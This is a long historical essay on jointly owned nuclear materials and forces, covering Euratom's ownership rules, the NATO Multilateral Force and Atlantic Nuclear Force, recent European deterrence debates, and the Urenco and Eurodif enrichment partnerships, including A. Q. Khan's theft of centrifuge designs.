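In Rome in March 1957, Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty founding the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). The treaty went further than the IAEA on ownership. Under Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), "special fissile materials shall be the property of the Community." The rule covers plutonium and enriched uranium that a member state, company or person produces or imports, if the material is subject to Euratom's safeguards.

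Euratom's ownership of fissile material was less unusual in 1957 than it sounds now, because American law then gave the US government title to all such material in the country. When the United States sold fissile material abroad, it required the buying government to keep title rather than pass it to a private firm. The United States allowed private ownership in 1964, but Euratom kept its rule.

Article 87 removes most of the ownership rights that Article 86 appears to give the Community. Whoever has properly acquired the material has an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to the treaty's rules on safeguards, supply, and health and safety. The Community may therefore never get its uranium back, because the holder is entitled to burn it. Euratom's planners had considered an arrangement closer to the leases proposed in 1946. A 1956 committee report proposed that the organisation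 lease out highly enriched fuel and other especially dangerous products, but the final treaty gave every holder the same right of use.

Article 91 leaves the ownership of everything outside this rule, including natural uranium, ores and reactors, to national law. The consultants of 1946 had wanted the international authority they proposed to own the useful deposits and the dangerous plants, but the Community owns neither.

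#### The Supply Agency

The treaty gives more practical power to a separate body, the Supply Agency. Under Article 52 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, only the Agency may sign contracts to supply ores, natural uranium or fissile material from inside or outside the Community. It also has an option on the output of producers in the member states, who must offer it to the Agency before they use, transfer or store it. The European Commission, the Community's executive, supervises the Agency and can veto its decisions.

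The wording of the Supply Agency's option shows how few rights the Community's ownership carries. To exercise its option on enriched uranium, the Agency must contract with the producer for the right to use and consume material that the Community already owns.

The Supply Agency may not discriminate between customers based on how they plan to use the material, unless the use is unlawful or breaks a condition set by a foreign supplier. Euratom's founders wanted to ensure equal access to fuel and to check, through safeguards, that holders used it as declared, but they did not prohibit France from building a bomb.

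#### Defence materials

Under Article 86, the Community owns only material subject to safeguards. Article 84 exempts from safeguards any material that a state is specially processing for defence, or has already processed and placed in a military establishment, so the Community does not own that material. It owned none of the plutonium in the first bomb France exploded, in 1960. In 2005 the Community's Court of Justice confirmed, in a case about a British naval research reactor, that the treaty does not cover military uses of nuclear energy.

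The Acheson-Lilienthal Report would have started by giving the international owner whatever was closest to a bomb, but Euratom lets a nuclear-armed member withdraw material from common ownership by assigning it to defence.

### Following one tonne of uranium

Suppose a Belgian power company buys eight tonnes of natural uranium in Canada through a contract that the Supply Agency concludes. A plant in the Netherlands enriches it to about 4 per cent uranium-235, which yields roughly one tonne of reactor fuel. The company burns the fuel in Belgium and then stores it.

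| Stage | Title | Custody | Right to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, before enrichment | Power company | Plant operator, on Dutch soil | Power company |
| Enriched uranium | Community | Plant operator, on Dutch soil | Power company |
| Fuel in the reactor | Community | Power company, on Belgian soil | Power company |
| Used fuel, containing plutonium | Community | Power company, on Belgian soil | Power company, under safeguards |

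When uranium is enriched, title to it passes to the Community, but the guards, the building and the company's plans stay the same.

The accounting entries for the material also cancel out. If the company's enriched uranium is worth €2 million, the Supply Agency's accounts under Article 89 credit the company with €2 million because the material has become Community property, and debit it €2 million because the Community has left the material in its hands. Neither side owes the other anything. If the price then falls to €1.5 million, the company bears the loss, and if the price rises, the company keeps the gain, because the treaty bars the Community from gaining or losing by changes in value.

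The used fuel contains about ten kilograms of plutonium, which might be enough for a bomb if somebody separated it. If Belgium fell out with its partners and barred access to the site, the Community could sue in the Court of Justice and the Supply Agency could stop arranging new fuel, but neither step would get the plutonium out of Belgium.

The Commission has a stronger power over companies. Under Article 83 it can punish a breach of safeguards by placing a firm under outside administration for up to four months, or by withdrawing its nuclear material. It put a German fuel manufacturer, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under administration in 1990. But member states have to enforce such penalties, so the power works against a firm whose government cooperates and would be little use against the government itself.

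### How the Court read the rule, and how the system works now

France bought and sold nuclear material without the Supply Agency. It argued that the treaty's chapter on supplies had lapsed because the treaty called for the Council of member governments to renew it after seven years, and the Council had not done so. In 1971 the Court of Justice held that the chapter remained in force and that France had violated it.

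The Court gave its main interpretation of the ownership rule in 1978, while governments were negotiating a convention to protect nuclear material from theft. Belgium had asked whether member states could join without the Community. The Court ruled that they could not, relying partly on the Community's ownership of fissile material and partly on its powers over supply and safeguards. It left matters such as prosecution and extradition to the states. Ownership therefore helped the Community secure a part in the negotiations, but it did not lead the Community to guard the material itself.

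In practice, power companies choose their own uranium suppliers and negotiate the terms, rather than buying from the Supply Agency as a monopoly trader. They then send the contract to the agency, which can refuse to sign it. In the 1990s it would approve a German company's purchase only if the uranium did not come from the former Soviet republics, and the Court upheld this condition in 1999. In 2025 the Commission planned to restrict the agency's signing of new contracts for Russian uranium. These interventions relied on the agency's right to conclude contracts and would have been possible even if the Community had owned no fissile material.

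Common title has lasted since 1958, through seven enlargements of the membership and a long period in which several members gave up nuclear power. One reason is that Article 90 requires unanimity to change it, but keeping it also places almost no burden on governments, so none has had much reason to try. Euratom shows that states can pool legal title for decades when it transfers neither custody nor use. The members were allies for most of that time, so their experience is weak evidence of whether rivals would accept even this much.

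Britain joined Euratom in 1973 and, by the time it left, held well over 100 tonnes of civil plutonium, the largest such stock in the world. When the transition period after its withdrawal ended on 31 December 2020, Euratom gave up title to the fissile material on British soil. Ownership generally passed to whoever already had the right to use the material, while the plutonium stayed in the same stores under the same guards.

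## The Multilateral Force: a jointly owned NATO missile fleet that was never built

In the early years of Euratom's joint title to its members' nuclear fuel, the United States offered its European allies a share in finished weapons. Under the plan, which became known as the Multilateral Force, several NATO members would have jointly owned and paid for a fleet of nuclear missiles, with sailors from different countries serving in the same crews. The governments discussed it from December 1960 until the mid-1960s. Those most interested settled on the ships, the missiles and the division of the cost, and the navies tried out a mixed crew at sea. But the governments never agreed on a lasting rule for deciding when to fire.

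### What each side feared

NATO depended on American nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet armies in Europe. *La Fuerza Multilateral y la multiplicidad nuclear en la OTAN* (Cumplido Muñoz, 2017) describes how two events shook European confidence in American protection. In 1956 Britain and France withdrew from Suez under Soviet nuclear threats, and their governments learned that the United States would not necessarily use its arsenal to support their interests. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to American cities. European governments then had to ask whether an American president would defend Hamburg if he expected to lose New York.

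Some American officials feared that West Germany would be the next country to build a bomb, after Britain, which had tested one in 1952, and France, which did so in February 1960. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had renounced the production of nuclear weapons in 1954. An American analysis from February 1965, later published by the National Security Archive (1965), found that the Germans wanted above all to tie American nuclear power more tightly to Europe. They dreaded a war fought with short-range nuclear weapons on German soil and considered a credible threat against the Soviet Union itself their only real defence.

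These fears called for opposite remedies. Allies who doubted that the Americans would fire wanted missiles that Europeans could launch without American consent, while Americans who feared a German bomb wanted a veto over any launch.

### Two keys and a lock

In late 1957 the United States offered to station medium-range missiles in Europe under a dual-key system. The host country owned the missiles, while the United States kept ownership and custody of the nuclear warheads. If both governments decided to fire, the Americans would hand over the warhead, the host's crew would fit it to the missile, and an American officer and a host officer would each turn a key. Britain accepted in 1958, and Italy and Turkey followed in 1959. France refused to host missiles or warheads that it did not control.

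A launch therefore required the consent of both governments, which did not reassure an ally that feared American hesitation. The arrangement also relied on a few American guards on a base full of the host's troops. Members of Congress who toured European bases in 1960 were alarmed to find allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and ready to take off, with little more than an American sentry to stop an unauthorised flight.

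In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks, called permissive action links, for the American warheads meant for NATO forces. A locked warhead cannot go off until someone enters a code, which the United States keeps. A host government that overpowered the guards could not use the bomb immediately, but good engineers could in time build its fissile material into a new weapon. The locks would thus delay a government that seized a warhead, as the consultants of 1946 had hoped small stocks and denatured fuel would.

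Locks and keys also physically enforced the American veto, which had previously rested on a promise. They kept a German or Turkish officer from starting a war on his own, but also his government from defending itself with those weapons unless Washington agreed.

### From submarines to cargo ships

American general Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, suggested in 1959 that the alliance get its own missile force and become a "fourth nuclear power". In August 1960 Robert Bowie, a Harvard professor and former State Department official, gave the department a plan for doing so. The United States would first assign NATO five submarines, each carrying sixteen Polaris missiles, and later sell them to the alliance, which would operate them with crews from several countries. Because the allies would own and finance the force jointly, none could withdraw a vessel for its own use. The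 North Atlantic Council, on which all member governments sit, would decide whether to fire, except after a large-scale nuclear attack.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff disliked the plan. They thought mixed crews were impractical and expected shared ownership to complicate managing the fleet and ordering a launch. They preferred to put the allies' own nuclear forces under NATO command. President Eisenhower overruled them, and in December 1960 Secretary of State Christian Herter offered NATO the five submarines and their 80 missiles. According to Cumplido Muñoz, the allies were to buy about 100 more missiles. *The Multilateral Force debates* (Kustnetsov 2004) describes the offer as conditional on the Europeans devising a system for managing the force.

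Kennedy inherited the offer but was in no hurry to pursue it, because he wanted the allies to build up their conventional forces first. In June 1962 his ambassador to NATO, Thomas Finletter, told the other governments that medium-range missiles were "not urgently needed for military reasons", because existing American plans already covered the targets. If the allies wanted a force anyway, the United States would join one that was jointly owned, financed, controlled and manned. The State Department's *Instructions for the Permanent Representative to the North Atlantic Council (Finletter)* limited the force to about 200 missiles at first and required that it be at sea. Finletter was also to avoid appearing to submit an American plan.

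A deal to supply Britain with American missiles revived the project. The future of Britain's nuclear force had depended on Skybolt, an American missile that its bombers were to carry, and in late 1962 the United States cancelled it. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau in the Bahamas in December and asked for Polaris instead. Kennedy hesitated because the sale would preserve a separate British force, but he agreed in return for British support for a NATO force. Under one article of their agreement, countries would assign existing national weapons to NATO, with their own crews. Another article called for a new, jointly manned fleet.

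Britain and the United States could withdraw their national forces whenever they judged that their supreme national interests required it, according to *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* (1963), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*. An owner of the joint fleet would have no such right, so Britain, which already had bombs, could keep a right to withdraw that West Germany would not get.

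Kennedy offered France Polaris missiles on the same terms. President Charles de Gaulle publicly refused on 14 January 1963, at the press conference where he also rejected British entry into the European Economic Community. He said that France had neither submarines to launch the missiles nor warheads to fit them. He also doubted the right of withdrawal, arguing that a country that tried to pull its weapons out of the joint force's tangle of connections in a supreme emergency might paralyse them just when it needed them.

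The refusal made Kennedy more interested in the fleet, because he now feared that France might draw West Germany into a nuclear partnership. He sent the diplomat Livingston Merchant round the European capitals. In mid-February American officials still described the choice between surface ships and submarines as open, according to papers at the National Security Archive (1963). On 28 February the allies learned that the fleet would use surface ships. The Americans argued that these cost less than nuclear submarines, that European yards could build them and that crews could learn to run them quickly. The Germans were sceptical but accepted surface ships in April.

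A working group of interested governments began meeting in Paris in October 1963. Cumplido Muñoz gives the design on which it settled:

- 25 surface ships with merchant hulls, which the planners hoped would pass unnoticed among ordinary shipping;
- eight Polaris missiles on each ship, 200 in all;
- one base in the Mediterranean and one in the Atlantic;
- cost shares of 35 per cent each for the United States and West Germany, 15 per cent for Italy, 10 per cent for Britain and 5 per cent for the Netherlands;
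- votes in proportion to money on operational questions, but not on firing;
- an American officer on each ship in charge of the security codes and the maintenance of the missiles.

The US Navy had estimated that in the worst case the Soviet Union would destroy seven ships, which would leave 144 missiles. The planned cost shares were not commitments. Britain had promised nothing, and the Netherlands had not yet even agreed to join the talks.

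At sea, the force would have had no host country whose army could seize it, a problem the Acheson-Lilienthal Report could not solve for the plants it proposed in 1946. Sailors of one nationality trying to take over a ship would have had to overpower the rest of the crew, and would still have lacked the codes. This protection would have been weaker in port, and it applied only to capture. A government that ordered its sailors home during a crisis might have crippled a third of a ship's departments without casting a vote.

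### The trial on USS Claude V. Ricketts

Finletter had told the allies that the crew of every ship, and the teams handling its missiles, should be of mixed nationality. Three nationalities would be enough, he said, as long as none was "predominant". He did not say what percentage would count as predominant.

Many people doubted that such a crew could work. Time reported that Field Marshal Montgomery, the British wartime commander, called the idea "utter and complete poppycock" in the House of Lords and asked how a ship could fight with a crew from three countries. According to *National Security Action Memorandum No. 253* (Bundy, 1963), Kennedy asked in July 1963 for a study of an experimental ship, partly to test mixed crews and partly to show that the United States was still interested.

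The navies ran the experiment on an American guided-missile destroyer, the USS Biddle, which the US Navy renamed Claude V. Ricketts in July 1964 after the admiral who had directed the navy's 1962 study of the proposed fleet. The Americans served with sailors from West Germany, Italy, Greece, Britain, the Netherlands and Turkey. Cumplido Muñoz counts 172 Americans and 180 others, while The Big Nickel's *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success* lists two more American officers. The ship's officers assigned jobs by skill rather than nationality, and everyone worked in English. The ship visited European ports and took part in exercises before the experiment ended in December 1965.

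The cruise answered Montgomery's objection by showing that sailors from seven countries could live together and run a complicated warship for about 18 months. It was a weaker test of the fleet itself. One nationality predominated, since Americans made up nearly half the crew and supplied both the captain and his deputy, and the ship carried no Polaris missiles. The doubts about the fleet also concerned governments much more than sailors, and peacetime exercises could not show what the crew would do if their governments disagreed about a launch or if one country ordered its men ashore.

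### Who could order a launch

Kennedy's guidelines for Merchant proposed a committee that could fire the missiles only by unanimous vote, which gave every member a veto, including the United States. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Merchant told Kennedy that the United States did not yet need to give up its veto because it could insist on unanimity.

Requiring unanimous consent to fire made the proposed fleet a poor answer to European doubts, because adding an owner with a veto can make a launch less likely but never more likely. Suppose the United States, Britain and France each have an even chance of responding to an attack and decide independently. If each controls its own missiles, the chance that at least one responds is seven in eight. If all three must agree before anyone can fire a common force, the chance is one in eight. Real governments influence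 one another, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a Soviet planner might have feared a common fleet less than separate national ones for this reason.

The allies disliked one another's vetoes too. Kustnetsov writes that the Germans worried that other European countries could block the use of the weapons on German territory. Bonn therefore proposed unanimous decisions for a transitional period of some years, then majority decisions. Merchant had said that the United States was ready to re-examine unanimity in light of experience. Adenauer suggested in a letter to Kennedy, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Germany*, that the two positions could be reconciled.

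The allies could accept majority voting on firing the missiles as long as nobody asked whether the majority had to include the United States. If it did, only the United States would keep a veto, and if it did not, the allies could start a nuclear war against American wishes. If votes had followed the cost shares discussed in Paris, West Germany and Italy would together have held half of them, and either Britain or the Netherlands could have given them a majority. This explains why the working group let financial contributions determine votes on bases or maintenance but not on firing.

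Allowing the force to fire without American consent would also have spread nuclear weapons, since non-nuclear countries would have gained the power to use them. The Soviet Union is unlikely to have waited to learn how the members had voted before striking back at the country that made the missiles. American law was another obstacle. The Atomic Energy Act kept warheads in American custody, and the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, had warned in 1960 that Congress would have to approve any transfer to an international body.

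With the veto, however, the allies gained little. They would have jointly owned the fleet, helped plan its targets, and had the right to block the use of its 200 missiles. But Kustnetsov notes that the United States would still have held 95 per cent of NATO's nuclear weapons, and no ally could have blocked the use of those. The allies also could not have fired the 200 missiles if the Americans refused, which was what had worried Europeans in the first place. De Gaulle concluded that the real purpose was to absorb Europe's nuclear forces while giving the allies the illusion of a role.

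American officials hoped to soften this with what they called the European clause, which Johnson stated in December 1964 in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964). The charter of any force had to require American consent to firing, but the United States would reconsider the terms if the major nations of Europe some day achieved "full political unity", with a central authority able to decide on nuclear use. A single European government making one decision would have replaced Britain and France as separate nuclear powers, rather than forming a new committee of nuclear powers.

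But Johnson also required every member to approve any change to the charter. The United States could therefore have blocked any proposal to end its veto, and the allies could count only on a discussion. European unity was also a distant prospect in 1964, as de Gaulle had recently kept Britain out of the Economic Community. The clause was still a political liability, because the Soviet Union could point to it as a future route to nuclear weapons for West Germany.

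### Britain's Atlantic Nuclear Force

Britain never wanted the fleet. Its governments thought it expensive and doubted that it would calm German ambitions, arguing that a small share was more likely to make Germany want nuclear weapons. In May 1963 Kennedy urged Macmillan to take a more positive interest, in a telegram sent through the US embassy in London (State Department, 1963), but Macmillan kept putting off a decision. He did not want to refuse outright, because that might have isolated Britain in NATO and endangered the Polaris sale.

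In the summer of 1964, British officials made counter-proposals, including mixed crews for land-based aircraft and missiles. Wilhelm Grewe, West Germany's ambassador to NATO, thought they were trying to "denature" the project and that their suggestions served to draw out the talks (Grewe 1964, *Memorandum von Grewe*).

Harold Wilson, who had attacked the plan for the fleet while in opposition, became prime minister in October 1964. His government's *Atlantic Nuclear Force Her Majesty's Government Proposal* (1964) set out a larger scheme. Britain would contribute eight squadrons of bombers, 64 aircraft in all, and replace them with its Polaris submarines between 1968 and 1970. The United States would match the submarines at least one for one, giving a combined fleet of six or eight boats with 96 or 128 missiles. A smaller part of the force, for the non-nuclear allies, would be jointly owned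 and manned. The British preferred that this part consist of Minuteman missiles already in silos in the United States. They argued that a new surface fleet would add weapons NATO did not need, require money and men, and risk incidents at sea.

The British proposal went further on ownership than the Nassau agreement. Countries would transfer title to their forces to the common force's members collectively, and would leave those forces in it for as long as NATO existed. The owners would assign the force to NATO but could take it back under their own control in the last resort. Otherwise, a NATO member that had contributed nothing might block its use. Collective title served a practical purpose that it never served in Euratom, because it separated the governments that could decide on the force's use from those that only belonged to the alliance.

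The United States, Britain and France, if it joined, would each keep a veto over firing and over any change to the control system. Any country in the mixed part could also choose to have one. The British thought the members might later review the rules so that Europe cast a single vote, but they also wanted the charter to prohibit nuclear weapons from passing to a *group* of non-nuclear countries. These two ideas were compatible only if the United States kept its veto.

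The scheme left Britain in day-to-day control of its submarines and gave the surface ships only a minor role. It offered West Germany a share in missiles that would stay in silos on the American plains. In talks in Washington in December 1964, the British defence secretary, Denis Healey, conceded that even a joint Minuteman force would be only a fraction of American capacity, according to the National Security Archive (1964).

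### Paris, Moscow, Bonn and Washington

France had told the Germans in 1963 that it would understand if they joined the fleet, but in late October 1964, when an agreement between Johnson and Wilson seemed near, it began to oppose the project fiercely. Prime Minister Georges Pompidou said that German membership would end cooperation under the Franco-German friendship treaty of 1963. French officials threatened that France would leave NATO and disrupt the Economic Community. Chancellor Ludwig Erhard, who had succeeded Adenauer, was also facing a December deadline for a common European grain price, which would cost German farmers dearly. Many people came to see the grain and missile disputes as a single crisis.

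Erhard's party was divided. He, his foreign minister, Gerhard Schröder, and his defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, backed the fleet as a link to the United States. Franz Josef Strauss, a former defence minister, led a rival wing that wanted Europe organised around France and Germany. France had offered Germany a part in the French nuclear force in exchange for conventional troops. But in December de Gaulle told the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that he would not accept Germany having nuclear weapons, directly or indirectly, so the French alternative offered Germany hardly more control than the American one.

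The Soviet Union denounced the fleet as a way to satisfy German nuclear ambitions. After the 1963 partial ban on nuclear tests, it proposed a non-proliferation treaty that would keep West Germany from any access to nuclear weapons. Some British and American officials preferred such a treaty to the fleet, and more joined them after China's first nuclear test in October 1964. The Americans asked the Dutch foreign minister, Joseph Luns, to reassure Khrushchev that the fleet was meant to prevent unilateral control of nuclear weapons, not to give Germany such control.

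Most other allies were lukewarm. Canada, Denmark, Norway and Portugal declined to take part, Greece and Turkey wanted the United States to pay, and Italy's decision depended on a shaky coalition. Dutch cabinet minutes in the Wilson Center's *Present at the Undoing* show a divided government. In 1963 the foreign ministry listed six advantages of the fleet, all political. The defence minister, Piet de Jong, called it "inefficient, superfluous, and therefore undesirable", though he admitted he was open to the political case. The Dutch joined the talks but never took a final position on the fleet.

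Johnson and his advisers doubted that the Senate would approve a treaty. Days before Wilson's visit in December 1964, Johnson dropped the deadline and stopped pressing the Europeans. On 17 December he put his orders in writing. No American official was to push for a binding agreement or quarrel with France, and Washington would sign nothing that shut France out. But if the Europeans reached an agreement for their own reasons, American officials were not to obstruct it. Johnson still thought an agreement would take Britain out of strategic deterrence, make a separate German "nuclear adventure" less likely, and get the allies used to collective defence. According to the Wilson Center, he leaked the order to the *New York Times* so that supporters of the fleet on his own staff would obey it.

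### Why it failed

Kustnetsov attributes Johnson's decision to French opposition, British reluctance, the other allies' lack of enthusiasm and anxiety about relations between Paris and Bonn. Dutch records support the view that France was important. They also suggest that the Netherlands would probably have joined if others had gone ahead, and de Jong still thought the fleet inevitable in October 1964. The Americans and Germans were committed and the Italians were leaning towards joining, so a determined president might well have got his 25 ships with the American veto intact.

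If Johnson went ahead with the fleet, he faced a fight in the Senate, a breach with France and the loss of a possible treaty with the Soviet Union, all for missiles that his own government had called unnecessary. The Americans had justified the fleet as a political gesture to the allies, so it lost its purpose once it began to divide them. Kennedy had already worried in February 1963 that the project might collapse and discredit the United States, according to a note that State Department editors attached to Bundy's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963).

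The dispute over control explains why so few allies fought to save the fleet. If the fleet had let them act without the Americans, some would have endured French anger to get it, but Congress would have refused. The Germans valued it as a bond with Washington and a mark of equal standing, but other governments could do without either, so the plan could not survive much opposition. According to another record at the National Security Archive, Healey told the Americans that the force's main purpose was to satisfy Germany.

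### Consultation instead of ownership

In mid-1965 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed a committee of defence ministers that would discuss nuclear plans without owning any weapons. It first met that November. Erhard still asked Johnson for a "hardware" solution in December 1965, but by April 1966 Johnson's chief advisers all wanted to focus on consultation, and McNamara wanted to leave the European clause out of a presidential order on the subject, according to the State Department's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 345*. In December 1966 NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group, which France did not join. Ministers in the group discuss targets, deployments and guidelines for use.

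Kugler (1991) concludes in *The Great Strategy Debate* that the agreement on nuclear sharing and command largely settled European worries about the American commitment. In the Wilson Center's account, the group's easy start was a sign that the allies had really wanted cooperation. They may also have accepted consultation because ownership was no longer on offer. Either way, they gained information and influence over plans in peacetime, when there was time to argue, but the American president kept the decision to fire.

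The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then ruled out such a fleet. Under Article I, nuclear powers may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever". In 1967 American officials wrote an interpretation of this article for the allies and showed it to Soviet diplomats, who did not challenge it. The United States published it the next year. Under this interpretation, a jointly owned force would break the treaty, because a group of countries counts as a recipient. The United States could still keep bombs on allied territory as long as it controlled them until the alliance went to war, when the treaty would no longer bind. The interpretation also kept part of the European clause that the Americans had written for the fleet. A federated European state could inherit the weapons of a member such as France, provided that the new state controlled its own defence and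 foreign policy.

Many non-aligned countries reject this reading. They argue that a treaty against spreading nuclear weapons is worth little if it lapses when somebody is about to use one, and that pilots who train to drop American bombs already share in control of them. Russia, which tolerated the arrangement for decades, has also criticised it and cited it to justify putting its own weapons in Belarus.

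| Arrangement | Title | Custody | Operational control | Authority to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-key missiles, from 1958 | Host owns the missile, United States the warhead | Americans guard the warhead on the host's soil | Host crew with an American officer | Both governments must agree |
| Multilateral Force, as planned | Member countries jointly | Mixed crews at sea, with an American officer in charge of the codes | Mixed crews | Unanimity, or at least American consent |
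| Atlantic Nuclear Force, as proposed | Member countries jointly | National crews, with a mixed-manned part | A separate commander | Vetoes for the nuclear members and any mixed-force member that wants one |
| NATO nuclear sharing today | United States owns the bombs, host the aircraft | Americans guard the bombs on the host's soil | Host pilots | United States releases the bombs, and the host can refuse to fly |

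Independent analysts think about 100 American nuclear bombs remain in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. In a dispute with Washington, a host country could refuse to take part in a nuclear mission or demand that the bombs leave, but it could not use them without the American codes. The Multilateral Force would have made these countries joint owners of nuclear weapons, whereas under NATO sharing they supply aircraft to deliver American ones, with much the same American veto.

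### The European debate since 2025

Donald Trump's return to the presidency in 2025 revived the doubt of 1957 about whether the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend Europe. In February Friedrich Merz, soon to become German chancellor, said he wanted to talk to France and Britain about nuclear protection. In March President Emmanuel Macron opened a debate on how France's nuclear weapons could protect its European allies, but said the decision to use them would remain with the French president.

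Britain and France declared in July 2025 that their nuclear forces would stay independent but could be coordinated, and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both countries. They set up a joint steering group to oversee this coordination. A month earlier, Britain had announced that it would buy F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear sharing mission. Its air force would carry American bombs that only the United States can release, while its submarines would remain under the prime minister's orders.

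In March 2026 Macron went further in a speech at the Île Longue submarine base. France would enlarge its arsenal, allies could take part in exercises, and French nuclear-capable aircraft could deploy temporarily to their territory. He ruled out sharing the final decision on nuclear use. Poland or Germany might then host French aircraft, and could refuse them or ask them to leave, but would have no agreed right to block a launch. That is less control than Italy had over American missiles in 1959.

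Allies can doubt that France would use nuclear weapons to defend them, as they once doubted the United States. French strategists argued in the 1960s that no country would risk its own destruction for another, and Poland can now ask whether France would take that risk for it. France is closer to any European war than the United States is, so it has more at stake, but it has only about 300 warheads, while the United States has several thousand.

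National control of each nuclear force has an advantage that the Multilateral Force lacked. Russia has to consider what Washington, London and Paris might each do, and a refusal by one does not bind the others. NATO has recognised since 1974 that the separate British and French forces add to deterrence for this reason. The other allies gain extra protection and can consult the government that provides it, but they cannot order it to act.

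Some commentators want to go beyond that to a common European bomb. Majority voting over such a force would raise the same objection as in 1963, because a group of governments could fire weapons that most of them are not allowed to possess. The 1990 treaty on German reunification would be another obstacle, since Germany again renounced nuclear weapons in it. On the American reading of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only a European state with a single defence and foreign policy could lawfully take over the French arsenal, and no European government is proposing to create such a state.

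## Jointly owned enrichment plants and fuel banks

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands took part in the talks on a proposed NATO missile fleet. On 4 March 1970, a few years after that plan was abandoned, they signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo to build and own uranium enrichment plants together. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force the next day.

Of the activities the American consultants called dangerous in 1946, enrichment is the only one that states have owned jointly on a large scale. Thirteen countries shared a plutonium separation plant in Belgium, Eurochemic, but it was small and ran only from 1966 to 1974. Joint ownership makes commercial sense for enrichment because one plant can supply many reactors and costs more than most countries want to spend alone.

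Enriching uranium for power reactors is dangerous because it takes about three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90 per cent uranium-235, the level that weapon designers prefer. Natural uranium has about 139 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 4 per cent, the usual level for power reactors, has only 24. Joint owners therefore want an arrangement that gives each of them fuel without letting any of them enrich uranium to weapons grade.

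### Urenco

All three countries had been developing the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder in which the heavier molecules of a uranium gas drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. In December 1969 a British minister told Parliament how the three planned to combine their work (Hansard, 1969). One joint company, headquartered in Britain, would own and run the plants, and another, in Germany, would design and build them. The first plants, at Capenhurst in England and at Almelo, would together be able to fuel about three large reactors. The partnership took the name Urenco, and a plant opened at Gronau in West Germany in 1985.

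The treaty, published in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), entitles each country, or companies that it names, to an equal share in the joint companies. A Joint Committee with one member from each government supervises the companies and must approve the site of any major plant. All its decisions must be unanimous. Nobody may send centrifuge know-how, equipment or enriched uranium from the joint work to a fourth country unless all three governments agree.

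Each partner country also has a strong claim to fuel. The companies must try to fill every order from customers in the three countries, and they must fill an order if the customer's country pays whatever part of the extra cost the other two will not cover.

The unanimity rule soon caused friction. In 1978 many Dutch members of parliament opposed enlarging the Almelo plant to supply Brazil, because they wanted stricter control of the plutonium that Brazil's reactors would make. Britain and West Germany wanted to go ahead. The Dutch government had a formal veto, but its partners could build capacity elsewhere, and it eventually let the contract proceed.

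The treaty bars the joint companies from producing weapons-grade uranium for bombs, and it bars the partners from exploiting the centrifuge commercially outside the partnership. It did not stop Britain, which already had bombs, from building a separate centrifuge plant for its own military use. The other two partners had to rely on their Non-Proliferation Treaty promises and on inspection to reassure each other and everyone else.

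Since 1981 any partner has been free to leave on a year's notice. The partners would have to negotiate the consequences, but the treaty's rules on secrecy, inspection and non-proliferation stay in force until they agree on replacements. An arbitration panel can settle disputes by majority, but any of the three governments can keep a dispute away from the panel on security grounds, so serious disputes would probably never reach it.

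Geography gives the partners most of their protection. Each has a plant on its own soil and engineers who understand the machines, so a government that lost access to the other two plants could still make fuel. This is the strategic balance of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, applied to three allies.

### The theft from the Dutch side

Sharing the technology also meant sharing its secrets. In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco. A few months after India's first nuclear test in May 1974, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering his help. Late that year he spent some weeks helping to translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge into Dutch.

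The Dutch authorities became suspicious of Khan in 1975, and in October his firm moved him away from enrichment work. In December he left for Pakistan, taking centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that supplied the parts. Pakistan began building an enrichment plant at Kahuta the following year and tested nuclear bombs in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 1983 an Amsterdam court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison for attempted espionage, but an appeal court overturned the verdict in 1985 because nobody had properly served him the summons.

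The Joint Committee's unanimity rule covers transfers that governments decide on, so it did not stop Khan, who worked for a subcontractor two steps below the committee, from taking centrifuge secrets to Pakistan. The partnership made his theft easier, because there would otherwise have been little reason to send German centrifuge documents to Amsterdam for translation. National programmes are also vulnerable to spies, however. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, came to Los Alamos with the British team, but Americans there spied too. Each additional partner brings more offices and contractors, and poor security at any one of them can be enough for a theft.

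Urenco later found a way to supply centrifuges without sharing their designs. France decided in the 2000s to replace its old enrichment plant with centrifuges, and its nuclear company Areva bought half of the Urenco subsidiary that makes them. The treaty that France and Urenco's three founding governments signed in Cardiff in 2005 repeats the ban on producing weapons-grade uranium for bombs. The French plant, like the one Urenco built in New Mexico, receives the centrifuges as "black boxes" that its operators may run but not open.

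### Eurodif

In 1973 France founded Eurodif with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden to build a gaseous diffusion plant at Tricastin, in the south of France, but kept its technology to itself from the start. Sweden withdrew in 1974, and its 10 per cent share went to Iran the next year. According to *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* in Arms Control Today, the partners provided money and bought their enrichment from the plant but took no part in running it. The plant was subject only to French law.

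This left foreign engineers with much less to steal, and the host country already had nuclear weapons. The drawback was that the partners knew too little about the technology to judge, for example, whether Eurodif should invest in a new method.

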